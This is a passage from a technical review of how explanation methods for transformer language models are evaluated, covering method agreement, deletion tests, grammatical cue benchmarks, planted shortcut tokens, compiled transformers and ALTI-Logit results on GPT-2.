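Neely, Schouten and colleagues named this practice "agreement as evaluation" in *Order in the Court* (2021). They trace it to Jain and Wallace, who in 2019 rejected attention weights as explanations partly because the weights correlated weakly with gradient×input and with the effects of deleting single words. Neely and colleagues also count Abnar and Zuidema's tests of attention flow as an example.

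To see whether established methods could pass such a test, they compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of the Shapley value, Grad-SHAP (which builds on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT). They added attention as a sixth method, using rollout for DistilBERT and raw weights for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. They trained each model three times on each of five datasets and explained 500 texts per dataset.

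The table shows the average Kendall correlation for some of the pairs. The figures come from *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), which reports the same experiments more fully.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MNLI | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
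| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.05 means that two methods put 52.5 per cent of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The average correlation between the five attribution methods was 0.11 on DistilBERT and 0.43 on the BiLSTM, excluding the two pairs of methods in which one builds on the other.

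On DistilBERT, rollout's average correlation with the five methods was 0.17, slightly higher than their average correlation with one another. Anyone who rejected rollout for its low correlation would have to reject the other five as well.

If there were one ideal ranking, such low agreement would imply that at most one of the methods comes close to it. Neely and colleagues doubt that one exists. They argue that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings could be equally faithful. This fits the earlier algebra, in which gradients and deletion correctly measure different things. But it doesn't explain why Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP disagree, because both approximate Shapley values. Two accurate approximations using the same neutral input would agree, so a correlation of 0.04 suggests that at least one of them approximates poorly on DistilBERT.

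Correlation over all tokens can also exaggerate disagreement. In one SST-2 sentence, Neely and colleagues found that nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between methods was only 0.01.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, looked mainly at the top-ranked features, because people who use explanations do the same. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they often ran into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction.

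The researchers turned these concerns into metrics, which include feature agreement and rank agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear at the same position. The researchers compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news texts by topic, with $k = 11$, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

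A low rank agreement can make two methods look more different than they are. If one method's list is the other's shifted down by one place, the two share ten of their eleven top words but have a rank agreement of zero. In a text of 44 words, two random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25. The plain gradient and gradient×input reached a feature agreement of 0.61, which is well above chance, though more than a third of their top words differed.

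Agreement also depended on the type of method. On a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient×input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Agreement between the two pairs was consistently poor. This split matches the earlier distinction between sensitivity and contribution, since only gradient×input and integrated gradients multiply by the input. Two methods can therefore agree because their formulas share a step, or disagree because they measure different things.

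These studies support the complaint by Mohebbi and colleagues that gradients aren't a single standard. They provide little evidence about how well context-mixing measures agree among themselves, because the only ones they included were rollout and attention flow, which both combine raw attention weights. They also didn't yield a better reference. In 86 per cent of responses to a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, people either resolved conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them. Neely and colleagues suggest checking explanations against human intuition, but that tests plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness.

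### Deletion as the reference

Deletion also assigns importance to words, so the same objection applies to it, though researchers often treat it as a more direct test than a comparison with gradients. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that when only one token is deleted and the fall in probability recorded, AOPC becomes leave-one-out, one of the oldest attribution methods. They argue that a deletion test measures how similar two attribution methods are, and that calling the result faithfulness is a "logic trap".

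They demonstrated this with a BERT classifier on SST-2 and three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the prediction. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives from BERT and averages over them. HEDGE keeps the words being scored, replaces the rest of the sentence with padding tokens, and measures how strongly the kept words support the prediction. They tested the methods by altering 20 per cent of each sentence's words, either deleting them or replacing them with words predicted by BERT. They measured the results with AOPC, where higher is better, and the area under the probability curve (AUC), where lower is better.

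| Method | AOPC, deleted | AUC, deleted | AOPC, replaced | AUC, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.666 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | 0.391 | 0.617 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 |

Leave-one-out scores highest when the test deletes words, and Marg scores highest when it replaces them, so each does best on the test that resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues then designed a test to favour HEDGE by replacing the unimportant words with padding. HEDGE scored highest on it, with 0.978 against 0.935 for leave-one-out and 0.928 for Marg.

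They conclude, correctly, that an experimenter can make any of the three methods rank first. But HEDGE ranked first only when the test changed both which words it altered and how it altered them. It came last on all four ordinary tests. The choice of alteration can therefore decide the order of methods that are close, as Marg and leave-one-out are on AOPC with replacement, but it cannot produce every possible order.

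The same objection applies to Value Zeroing. Mohebbi and colleagues describe it as applying the idea of explaining by removing, and it did best in their blank-out test, which also works by removal. In the fine-tuned model, the next-best methods were DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which compare the input with a neutral one. We would expect this ranking if the test favored methods that resemble blank-out. The pre-trained model's results fit this pattern less well.

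The two kinds of removal differ, however, because only Value Zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed. Suppose a position has the residual vector (1, 0), and two tokens with the value vector (0, 1) each receive half of its attention. The output is (1, 1).

| Intervention | Output | Cosine distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero one value, weights fixed | (1, 0.5) | 0.05 |
| Delete one token, weights shift to the other | (1, 1) | 0 |
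| Zero both values, weights fixed | (1, 0) | 0.29 |

Deletion misses the redundant pair entirely because the second token receives the attention that went to the first. Blank-out can come close to missing the pair too. Value Zeroing gives each token a small score, but the two scores add up to less than the joint effect of 0.29.

Value Zeroing is partly independent of the blank-out reference because it keeps attention weights fixed. It avoids errors caused by redistributed attention or by the model's response to an unfamiliar token. It also measures changes in vectors at each layer and never uses the output probability. If it were equivalent to blank-out, the correlation between them would be far above 0.31. But both methods can underrate redundant words, and agreement between them doesn't rule out that error.

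### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between methods can still count as evidence. Two thermometers that work on different principles can support each other's readings even if nobody has calibrated either, because they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. The strength of the evidence depends on how often an unfaithful measure would agree with the reference anyway.

If a measure is as likely to be faithful as not before the test, the probability that it is faithful after it agrees with the reference is

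$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{p_F}{p_F + p_U} ,$$

where $p_F$ is the probability that a faithful measure agrees with the reference and $p_U$ is the probability that an unfaithful one does. These invented values show how much the result depends on both:

| $p_F$ | $p_U$ | Probability of being faithful after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

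In the first row, an unfaithful measure rarely agrees with the reference by chance, so agreement is strong evidence that the measure is faithful. In the second row, the measure and the reference share so many steps that even an unfaithful measure usually agrees, and the probability that the measure is faithful barely rises from 0.5. In the third row, the reference is poor, so a faithful measure often disagrees with it, and agreement is evidence against the measure.

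A second reference helps only if its errors can differ from the first's. With the values in the first row, agreement with two independent references raises the probability to 0.98. If the second reference agrees whenever the first does, the probability stays at 0.89. Testing GlobEnc against several unsigned gradient norms would therefore add less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

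The size of $p_U$ for GlobEnc and gradient×input depends partly on what the two methods share, which is the input embeddings, the intact text and an unsigned Euclidean norm. The norm-based score with only the first normalization shares the same features with gradient×input, but their correlation on SST-2 was negative. The shared features therefore don't guarantee agreement, which counts in GlobEnc's favour.

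Choosing the best of several candidates makes accidental agreement more likely. If each of eight unfaithful measures had an independent 0.1 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one did would be 0.57. GlobEnc was the best of eight related measures, but probably not by luck, because it ranked first on three tasks and in two further models. An error in gradient×input itself would affect all of these tests, so repeating the comparison doesn't protect against it.

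By this standard, the deletion results for ALTI and DecompX are better evidence, at least that these measures explain the model's prediction. Both use only the intact text, so a procedure shared with the deletion test can't easily explain why they predict the effects of removing words.

Perfect agreement between attribution methods is not always evidence that they are accurate. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied to layer 7 of GPT-2 Small a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from these features, and scored each feature's importance to the probe with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient×input. For a linear probe, the three formulas reduce to the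 same expression, so their correlation of 1 only confirms that the code is correct.

The methods can differ on a probe with a hidden layer, where the correlations between the three ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 across 116 features. The researchers then increased each feature's activation at the last token and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

| Method, non-linear probe | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with the signed effect |
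|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient×input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

None of the signed correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for an intervention. Their result is weaker support for this than it appears, because the scores explain the probe while the intervention measures GPT-2's behaviour. Three methods that described the probe perfectly would agree with one another and could still match GPT-2's behaviour poorly. Intervening on the features and measuring the change in the probe's output would show whether the mismatch comes from the attribution methods or from the difference between the probe and GPT-2. The study also covers only one small model and one layer.

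Other work suggests that attribution methods can agree without being faithful to the model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six methods on BERT-based classifiers for lexical bias, a systematic preference for particular words, and for position bias. It reports that the scores show certain types of systematic bias. Two methods that both favoured the start of a sentence would agree to some extent whatever the model did, and two with opposite preferences would disagree even if both also tracked the model.

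Agreement between methods also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much explanations disagree by changing how the model is trained. Agreement produced by such training is not evidence that the same methods are right about an ordinary model. The gap between DistilBERT and the BiLSTM shows how much agreement can change with the model when the methods stay the same.

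Methods for attributing a model's behaviour to its training examples also tend to agree within families. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods from four families and finds high agreement within each family, but concludes that methods from different families are not reliable proxies for one another. It recommends that designers of a new method report how it aligns with the existing families. For context-mixing measures, such a comparison would show whether a new score provides independent evidence or largely duplicates an existing score.

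### Agreement between training seeds

A measure can also be compared with itself across models. Ferrando and colleagues took ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, fine-tuned them on SST-2, and computed each measure's scores for the same sentences in every model. They wanted to test implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions.

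For each pair of models, they compared the quarter of tokens with the highest scores, using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of top tokens. In a 20-token sentence, each set has five tokens. If four of them are the same, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67, and if three are, it is 3/7, or 0.43. The researchers also calculated Spearman correlations over the full rankings. ALTI's scores varied less between the models than the gradient-based scores did on both measures, which they take as a sign that ALTI is more robust.

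Stability is useful if you don't want an explanation to depend on a random seed. But a rule that always ranks tokens from left to right would be perfectly stable across all ten models and give no information about any of them. The seed test can't distinguish that rule from ALTI, even though ALTI's deletion results show that it is clearly better.

ALTI may also be more stable partly because it ignores the classification head. Differences between the ten models' classification heads can't directly affect its scores, but they do affect gradients of the output. If those heads use the final vector differently, the gradient scores should vary too.

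Low stability doesn't prove that a measure is bad either, because models with the same predictions can reason differently. Ju and colleagues showed a related problem in a model that selects a fifth of a sentence's words and then classifies the sentence from those words alone. They searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10 per cent of the words altered, 31.8 per cent of SST-2 sentences had a version for which the model selected none of the same words. These were worst cases, and the search varied the sentence rather than the seed. Still, with only two possible labels, the same prediction is weak evidence of the same reasoning.

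The seed test relies on implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. This is reasonable for explanations of what a model computes, but doubtful for context-mixing measures, which are supposed to describe how the model computes it. Two networks can compute the same function while moving information between tokens in different layers or along different routes. A measure that describes those routes should give the networks different layer scores, and may give them different rollout scores as well.

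A more informative test would compare the variation in the scores with the variation in the models. One could zero the same token's value vectors in all ten models and record how much the effects differ from seed to seed. If the effects differed widely but a measure's scores hardly changed across seeds, the measure would be too stable.

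## Can tasks with a known answer supply the ground truth?

In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the missing word has to be "do" rather than "does" because "pictures" is plural, and no other word determines the choice. A model that reliably gets such sentences right must be using the cue word, here "pictures", so a measure that assigns no importance to that word anywhere has missed something the model uses. The cue word seems to provide the ground truth that the other tests lack, since grammar identifies it without gradients or deletion.

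In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues recommend such controlled tasks for this reason. They used five datasets from BLiMP, a benchmark of minimally different pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. Some of the sentences test verbs, as above. Others test determiners ("Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums", with "these" or "this") or reflexive pronouns ("Many teenagers were helping ___", with "themselves" or "herself"). They used a parser to mark the cue word in each sentence, then fine-tuned BERT on half of the 4,276 sentences and tested the measures on the other half. Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.99.

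For each layer, they took the masked position's row of scores, scaled it to sum to one, and compared it with the cue word in two ways. Score mass is the share of the row that falls on the cue. Average precision depends only on the order in which the scores rank the tokens, and for a one-token cue it equals one divided by the cue's rank. In a ten-token sentence, random scores would give an average score mass of 0.1 and an average precision of about 0.29.

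Value Zeroing put more weight on the cue than the other context-mixing measures across all layers. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Multiplying the attention weights by the value vectors and taking norms greatly improved the result, but adding the residual connection and the first normalization reduced the cue's weight to almost nothing again. GlobEnc and ALTI also did poorly on single layers but improved with rollout. Value Zeroing also led in RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and its results hardly changed when the researchers replaced cosine distance with Euclidean distance or a rank correlation.

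### Why some measures miss the cue

Attention weights can score below chance even when the model attends to the cue. Suppose one of BERT's twelve heads gives all its attention to the cue, while the other eleven attend only to CLS and the separator. The average weight on the cue is then 1/12, or 0.083, which is below the random 0.1. That head could still supply the whole answer if the vectors from the special tokens are short. This would also explain why norms do much better than raw weights.

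The residual connection may explain the other failures, because the norms with the residual, GlobEnc and ALTI all add its contribution to the masked position's own score. Mohebbi and colleagues' description implies that this score stayed in the row. If a measure correctly gives 80 per cent of the row to the position itself, the cue can receive at most 20 per cent, even when it is the only source of context. If the position itself always ranks first, the cue's average precision can't exceed 0.5. Value Zeroing avoids both limits because it leaves the residual out of the comparison.

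A measure's result on this test therefore depends partly on whether it counts the masked position's own score. Dropping that score and rescaling the rest would show whether GlobEnc and ALTI fail to find the cue among the other words.

### What a right answer shows

The accuracy figures show that BERT uses the cue in most sentences. If BERT used the cue in a share $q$ of sentences and guessed between two equally common answers in the rest, its accuracy would be $q + (1-q)/2$. An accuracy of 0.96 then gives $q = 0.92$, and 0.99 gives $q = 0.98$.

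But this doesn't show which layer brings the cue's number to the masked position, or which route the number takes. As in the probing test, it may arrive through another token, such as "of", in which case only rollout should reveal the cue.

Higher alignment in every layer is therefore not obviously better. If most of the transfer happens in layers 4 and 9, where the probe in the same study improved sharply, a correct score should be high in those layers and could be low in the others. A measure that highlighted "pictures" in all twelve layers would then score best on the test despite being wrong about ten of them.

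A method could also pass this test without looking at the model. The parser that marked the cue words would get a perfect score on both metrics in every layer of every model, even an untrained one. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, its scores would be plausible but not faithful. Value Zeroing doesn't have access to the parser and computes its scores from the model's own vectors, so its success is better evidence than the parser's would be. Still, the test can't distinguish a score that reflects the model's computation from one that favours grammatical subjects.

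The model's mistakes could help test whether a measure is faithful. With an accuracy of 0.96, the pre-trained BERT should get about 86 of the 2,138 test sentences wrong. If it failed because it didn't use the cue, a faithful measure should give the cue less weight in those sentences than in the ones the model got right, while a measure that merely matches grammar would not. This comparison would need no new experiments on the model.

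Failure in this test is somewhat more informative than success, at least after rollout. If the model needs a word but a whole-model score ranks it near the bottom, either the measure or the method of combining layers has failed to capture the word's contribution.

### Other nouns and other cues

Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability by 0.99 in the sentence "The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus", where the choice is between "were" and "is". Value Zeroing, combined by rollout, ranks "pictures" as the main influence, while the attention-based methods tend to highlight CLS. The gradient-based methods favour "hat", which surprises Mohebbi and colleagues, who treat that word as a distraction.

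The size of the fall suggests a different reading, that "hat" also influences the prediction. The two probabilities sum to one, so if the model had only lost its evidence, the probability of "were" would have dropped to about 0.5. Instead it fell by 0.99, from nearly one to almost zero. The model became nearly certain of "is", and the obvious source of that certainty is "hat", the singular noun that was left. In the full sentence, "hat" may well favor the wrong verb but have less effect than "pictures". An unsigned score that ranks "hat" highly would then reflect a real influence, although ranking it above "pictures" would still be hard to defend. Fine-tuning could also have left BERT with a preference for "is" when no noun is clear. Blanking out both nouns would separate these explanations, because the probability of "were" should return to about 0.5 if "hat" is responsible.

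The assumption of a single cue also doesn't hold for some of the sentences. In "Many teenagers were helping ___", "Many" and "were" are plural too. A model could choose "themselves" without using "teenagers", and a measure that correctly showed this would score lower if the annotation marked only the noun.

Labels can be wrong as well. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras and colleagues built a larger test from about 29,000 natural sentences, with the verb's subject as the known answer. An earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence, which may belong to a different verb if the sentence has several clauses. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the subject's rank) on the small version of GPT-2 was about 0.60 in that benchmark and 0.81 with corrected labels. Arras and colleagues attribute the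 0.21 gap to the labelling error, and it is as large as many of the differences between methods. They also evaluated only sentences that the model got right, so we can't tell from their results how the methods behave on its mistakes.

When a text contains several sufficient cues, grammar no longer determines which one should score highest. In "Mary loves playing the piano. She practices every day, and her music teacher says ___ is very talented", any of "Mary", "She" and "her" is enough to choose the pronoun. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi studied biographies with two to six such cues in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024). According to Value Zeroing, BERT relied mainly on the first cue, especially after fine-tuning, while GPT-2 relied on the later ones. Norm-based scores gave the same result for BERT but could not be run on GPT-2. Raw attention and rollout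 showed no clear pattern.

A correct answer is consistent with all of these accounts, so Amirzadeh and colleagues tested them by intervening on the model. They swapped all the gendered words and names in a copy of each text, ran the copy through the model, and stored its value vectors. They then ran the original text, replaced one token's value vector in one layer with the stored one, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. In BERT, replacing the first cue's value vector had the largest effect, which matched the Value Zeroing result.

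This is a better reference than grammar because it depends on the model and works on individual layers. However, it isn't independent of Value Zeroing, since both methods change value vectors and leave the attention weights alone. The swapped text also changes all the cues at once, so the stored vector at the position of "Mary" in a later layer may already contain gender information from "She" and "her". Replacing that vector would then test more than the one word. Swapping one cue at a time would avoid this. A correlation between the two sets of scores would show how closely they agree, which readers can only judge by eye from the published averages.

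### Planting the evidence

Researchers can train a model to use particular words, so they don't have to guess which ones it uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* with film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB and with a dataset of toxic comments. They enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent with examples that contained new, meaningless tokens, and labelled these examples by the tokens alone.

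The researchers used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the last two, the researchers added only one of the tokens to ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model had to learn the combination.

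Two checks show that the models rely on the shortcut. BERT models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time on test texts whose labels follow the planted rule. Models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, which is chance, so the other words in those texts don't reveal the label. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 points, so the models had also learned the real task.

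The table gives each method's precision on BERT, which is the share of planted tokens that the method ranks first (for a single token) or in the top two (for a pair). LIME here replaces tokens with the unknown-word token and uses 3,000 altered texts, and integrated gradients starts from a baseline of mask tokens.

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, with context | SST-2, ordered | IMDB, single | IMDB, with context | IMDB, ordered |
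|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gradient×input, signed | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The plain gradient is almost perfect, while signed gradient×input often misses even a single token that alone decides the answer. This ranking depends on the architecture. On an LSTM, gradient×input found the single token every time, and the plain gradient found only about half of the tokens in most of the two-token tests. Bastings and colleagues report one training run per setting, but results on Arras and colleagues' natural sentences show the same ranking for BERT-base. The plain gradient put the verb's subject among the top two tokens in 78 per cent of cases and gradient×input did so in 29 per cent, compared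 with 8 per cent expected by chance.

In Zhou and Shah's deletion tests on film reviews, however, the plain gradient was the weakest method apart from a random order. This is probably because a planted shortcut has one or two decisive tokens and little else to rank, whereas an ordinary review contains words that push the prediction in opposite directions, which an unsigned score can't distinguish. A measure may therefore be good at finding a decisive token but bad at ranking the words of an ordinary text, or the reverse.

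Bastings and colleagues tested signed gradient×input, whereas GlobEnc's validation used the unsigned form, so the poor figures in the last row don't directly undermine that validation.

With a planted shortcut, we know which input tokens decide the prediction, but not how much credit each token of a pair deserves or in which layer their information reaches CLS. The planted tokens are also unusual because they did not appear in BERT's pre-training data. The experiment did not include any context-mixing measures, and no published study appears to have added one. Adding one would be easy, since ALTI, GlobEnc and DecompX all produce a ranking for CLS. ALTI and GlobEnc scores have no sign, but that would do little harm here because the planted tokens are by far the strongest influence.

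### Networks with a known computation

Knowing the ground truth for the layers as well requires knowing how the whole network works. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set all the weights of several LSTMs by hand. In one task, the network takes a string of the letters a to d and outputs whether it contains "a" followed later by "b", or one of three other such pairs. Hao built two networks for this task. One uses counters, and the other imitates a finite-state automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the string. Both classify every string correctly.

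Hao then removed the highest-scored letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair was left. A shortened string is still a valid input, unlike a damaged English sentence. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better. Occlusion replaces one letter's input vector with zeros.

| Method | Network with counters | Network with automaton |
|---|---|---|
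| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient×input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient alone | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients performs almost as well as possible on one network and no better than chance on the other, although both networks give the same answers. A method that passes a known-answer test on one model can therefore fail on another that behaves identically. With a trained model, nobody knows in advance which case applies.

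Even in these tasks, the correct scores are partly a matter of choice. In the string "aacb", each "a" forms a pair with the "b". Removing one "a" leaves the other to form the pair, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Hao counts this as an error, because every letter that belongs to a pair should get some credit. That rule is sensible, but knowing every weight in the network doesn't determine whether redundant inputs should get credit, and blank-out scores and DecompX differ on the same question for redundant words.

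Hao's networks can't test context-mixing measures because they are LSTMs, which have no attention, but there are transformers whose computations are known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. The program is written in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers can compute. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the token vectors, so one can read off what every layer does.

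One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", a feed-forward network first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. Attention at the last position then averages these marks with equal weights, which gives 0.5. The following scores for the first three tokens are easy to work out by hand.

| Token | Attention weight | Contribution to the fraction | Change in the fraction after deletion |
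|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.25 | 0 | +0.17 |
| c | 0.25 | 0 | +0.17 |

The contribution vectors of "a" and "c" are zero, and setting their values to zero changes nothing. Yet deleting either of them changes the fraction as much as deleting the "x" does, because they take up a share of the attention. The raw attention weights match the sizes of these deletion effects exactly. The three columns differ even though we know exactly how this network works, because each measures something different.

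Other programs give an answer that doesn't depend on such choices. Tracr can compile a program that sorts numbers. In the compiled model, the first attention layer and feed-forward network work out where each number belongs, and the second attention layer moves it there. For the input "3 1 2", the second attention layer at the first position should read only from the position that holds the 1. Under any rule for dividing credit, a score for that layer is wrong if it assigns the 3 or the 2 a contribution through attention. The 3 and the 2 did affect where the 1 went, but they did so in the first layer. This test would check a layer score directly, without rollout or a classification head.

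Lindner and colleagues proposed compiled models as a ground truth for interpretability methods and left tests of gradient-based attribution to later work. There seems to be no published test of a context-mixing measure on such a model either. Compiled models leave out layer normalization, so they can't be used to test whether a measure should count one normalization or both. They also keep every variable in separate dimensions, whereas trained models pack many features into the same ones. Lindner and colleagues can reduce this second problem by training a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions while preserving the network's computation.

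Recent work mostly still uses the older references. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compares three versions of rollout (with no residual, a residual fixed at one half, and a measured residual) against gradient-based influence. In 2025, Arras and colleagues still listed planted shortcuts and hand-built networks as directions for future evaluation.

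## Do the tests carry over to language models that generate text?

Nearly all the results so far come from encoders with at most a few hundred million parameters. Language models that generate text are now much larger and are usually decoders, transformers that compute each token's vector from only that token and earlier ones. A decoder predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so researchers use that position's row of scores instead of the CLS row.

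### Why rollout favours early tokens

In a decoder, each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so every position can draw on the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that this would bias both rollout and attention flow toward early tokens. They advised researchers to normalize for the receptive field, the set of tokens each position can draw on, before using either method on a decoder.

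The bias toward the first token can be strong even when no attention head prefers that token. Suppose a text has four tokens and every position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. With the residual fixed at one half, the last position's rollout scores after one layer are 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.625, from the first token to the last. After twelve layers they are 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.004. This happens because the first position can see only itself and so keeps all the credit that reaches it, while part of the credit at every later position moves toward the start in each layer. In an encoder with equal attention, each token would end up with about 0.25.

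Dividing each score by the score that equal attention would produce corrects for the restricted view but not for large attention weights on the first token. In an example from *DePass* with the prompt "The capital of France is", the average attention weight is 0.30 on the marker that opens the text and 0.14 on each word. Rollout gives the marker 0.35 and each word 0.13, so it can't rank "France" above "of".

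### Explaining one word out of thousands

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. After "A report about the Impressionists", the logit of "has" depends both on whether a verb fits and on whether that verb should be singular. Contrastive explanations, which Yin and Neubig proposed in 2022, isolate the choice between singular and plural by explaining the difference between the logits of "has" and "have". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. This removes a problem with the masked-verb sentences, where context-mixing measures assigned importance to words that only showed what kind of word belonged in the gap.

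Rollout, GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing can't by themselves give contrastive explanations, such as why a model predicts "has" rather than "have", because their scores are the same for both words. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces ALTI-Logit, which combines ALTI with the logits.

The method uses the fact that, because of the residual connections, the final vector is the original embedding plus everything that the attention blocks and feed-forward networks have added. Multiplying it by the output vector $U_w$ for token $w$ gives the logit, which is therefore also a sum. Leaving out biases,

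$$\text{logit}_w = x_t^0 U_w + \sum_\ell o_t^\ell U_w + \sum_\ell \sum_{j \le t} T_{t,j}^\ell(x_j^{\ell-1})\,U_w ,$$

where $t$ is the last position, $o_t^\ell$ is the feed-forward output in layer $\ell$, and $T_{t,j}^\ell(x_j^{\ell-1})$ is position $j$'s contribution to the attention output.

The last term gives how many logits each position adds in each layer. The vector at each position is already a mixture of tokens, so ALTI-Logit divides the position's logits among those tokens according to ALTI's rollout shares. In one example, two positions add 10 and 4 logits, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. "Upon" then receives $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$ logits. A simpler version, called Logit, skips this step and credits each position's logits to the token there.

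ALTI's shares are never negative, so this division can't show that two words had opposite effects within one vector. Suppose a vector adds −5 to a logit because "not" contributes −7 and "good" contributes +2. If ALTI gives the two words equal shares, each receives −2.5, even though "good" raised the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that ALTI-Logit also keeps the feed-forward outputs as a separate term. If a feed-forward network at the last position supplies the answer "Paris", ALTI-Logit doesn't credit that part of the logit to any word in the prompt.

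### Testing ALTI-Logit

Ferrando and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion. They again used grammatical rules to choose the cue word that served as the reference. They left out two sets of BLiMP sentences because phrases such as "many people" contain two cues. They also added the indirect-object task, in which the model must complete sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" with the name "Evelyn".

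The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the cue for GPT-2 XL. Higher values are better. Distance is the average number of tokens back to the cue.

| Task | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Deleting one token | Gradient norm | Gradient×input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 1 | 0.539 | 0.655 | 0.326 | 0.255 | 0.486 | 0.465 |
| The same, with an adjective between | 2.1 | 0.615 | 0.932 | 0.631 | 0.205 | 0.352 | 0.413 |
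| Word permitted by "even" | 3.2 | 0.711 | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.820 | 0.586 | 0.594 |
| Living agent after a passive verb | 3.3 | 0.514 | 0.368 | 0.506 | 0.721 | 0.440 | 0.369 |
| Verb after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.945 | 0.873 | 0.576 | 0.686 | 0.477 | 0.510 |
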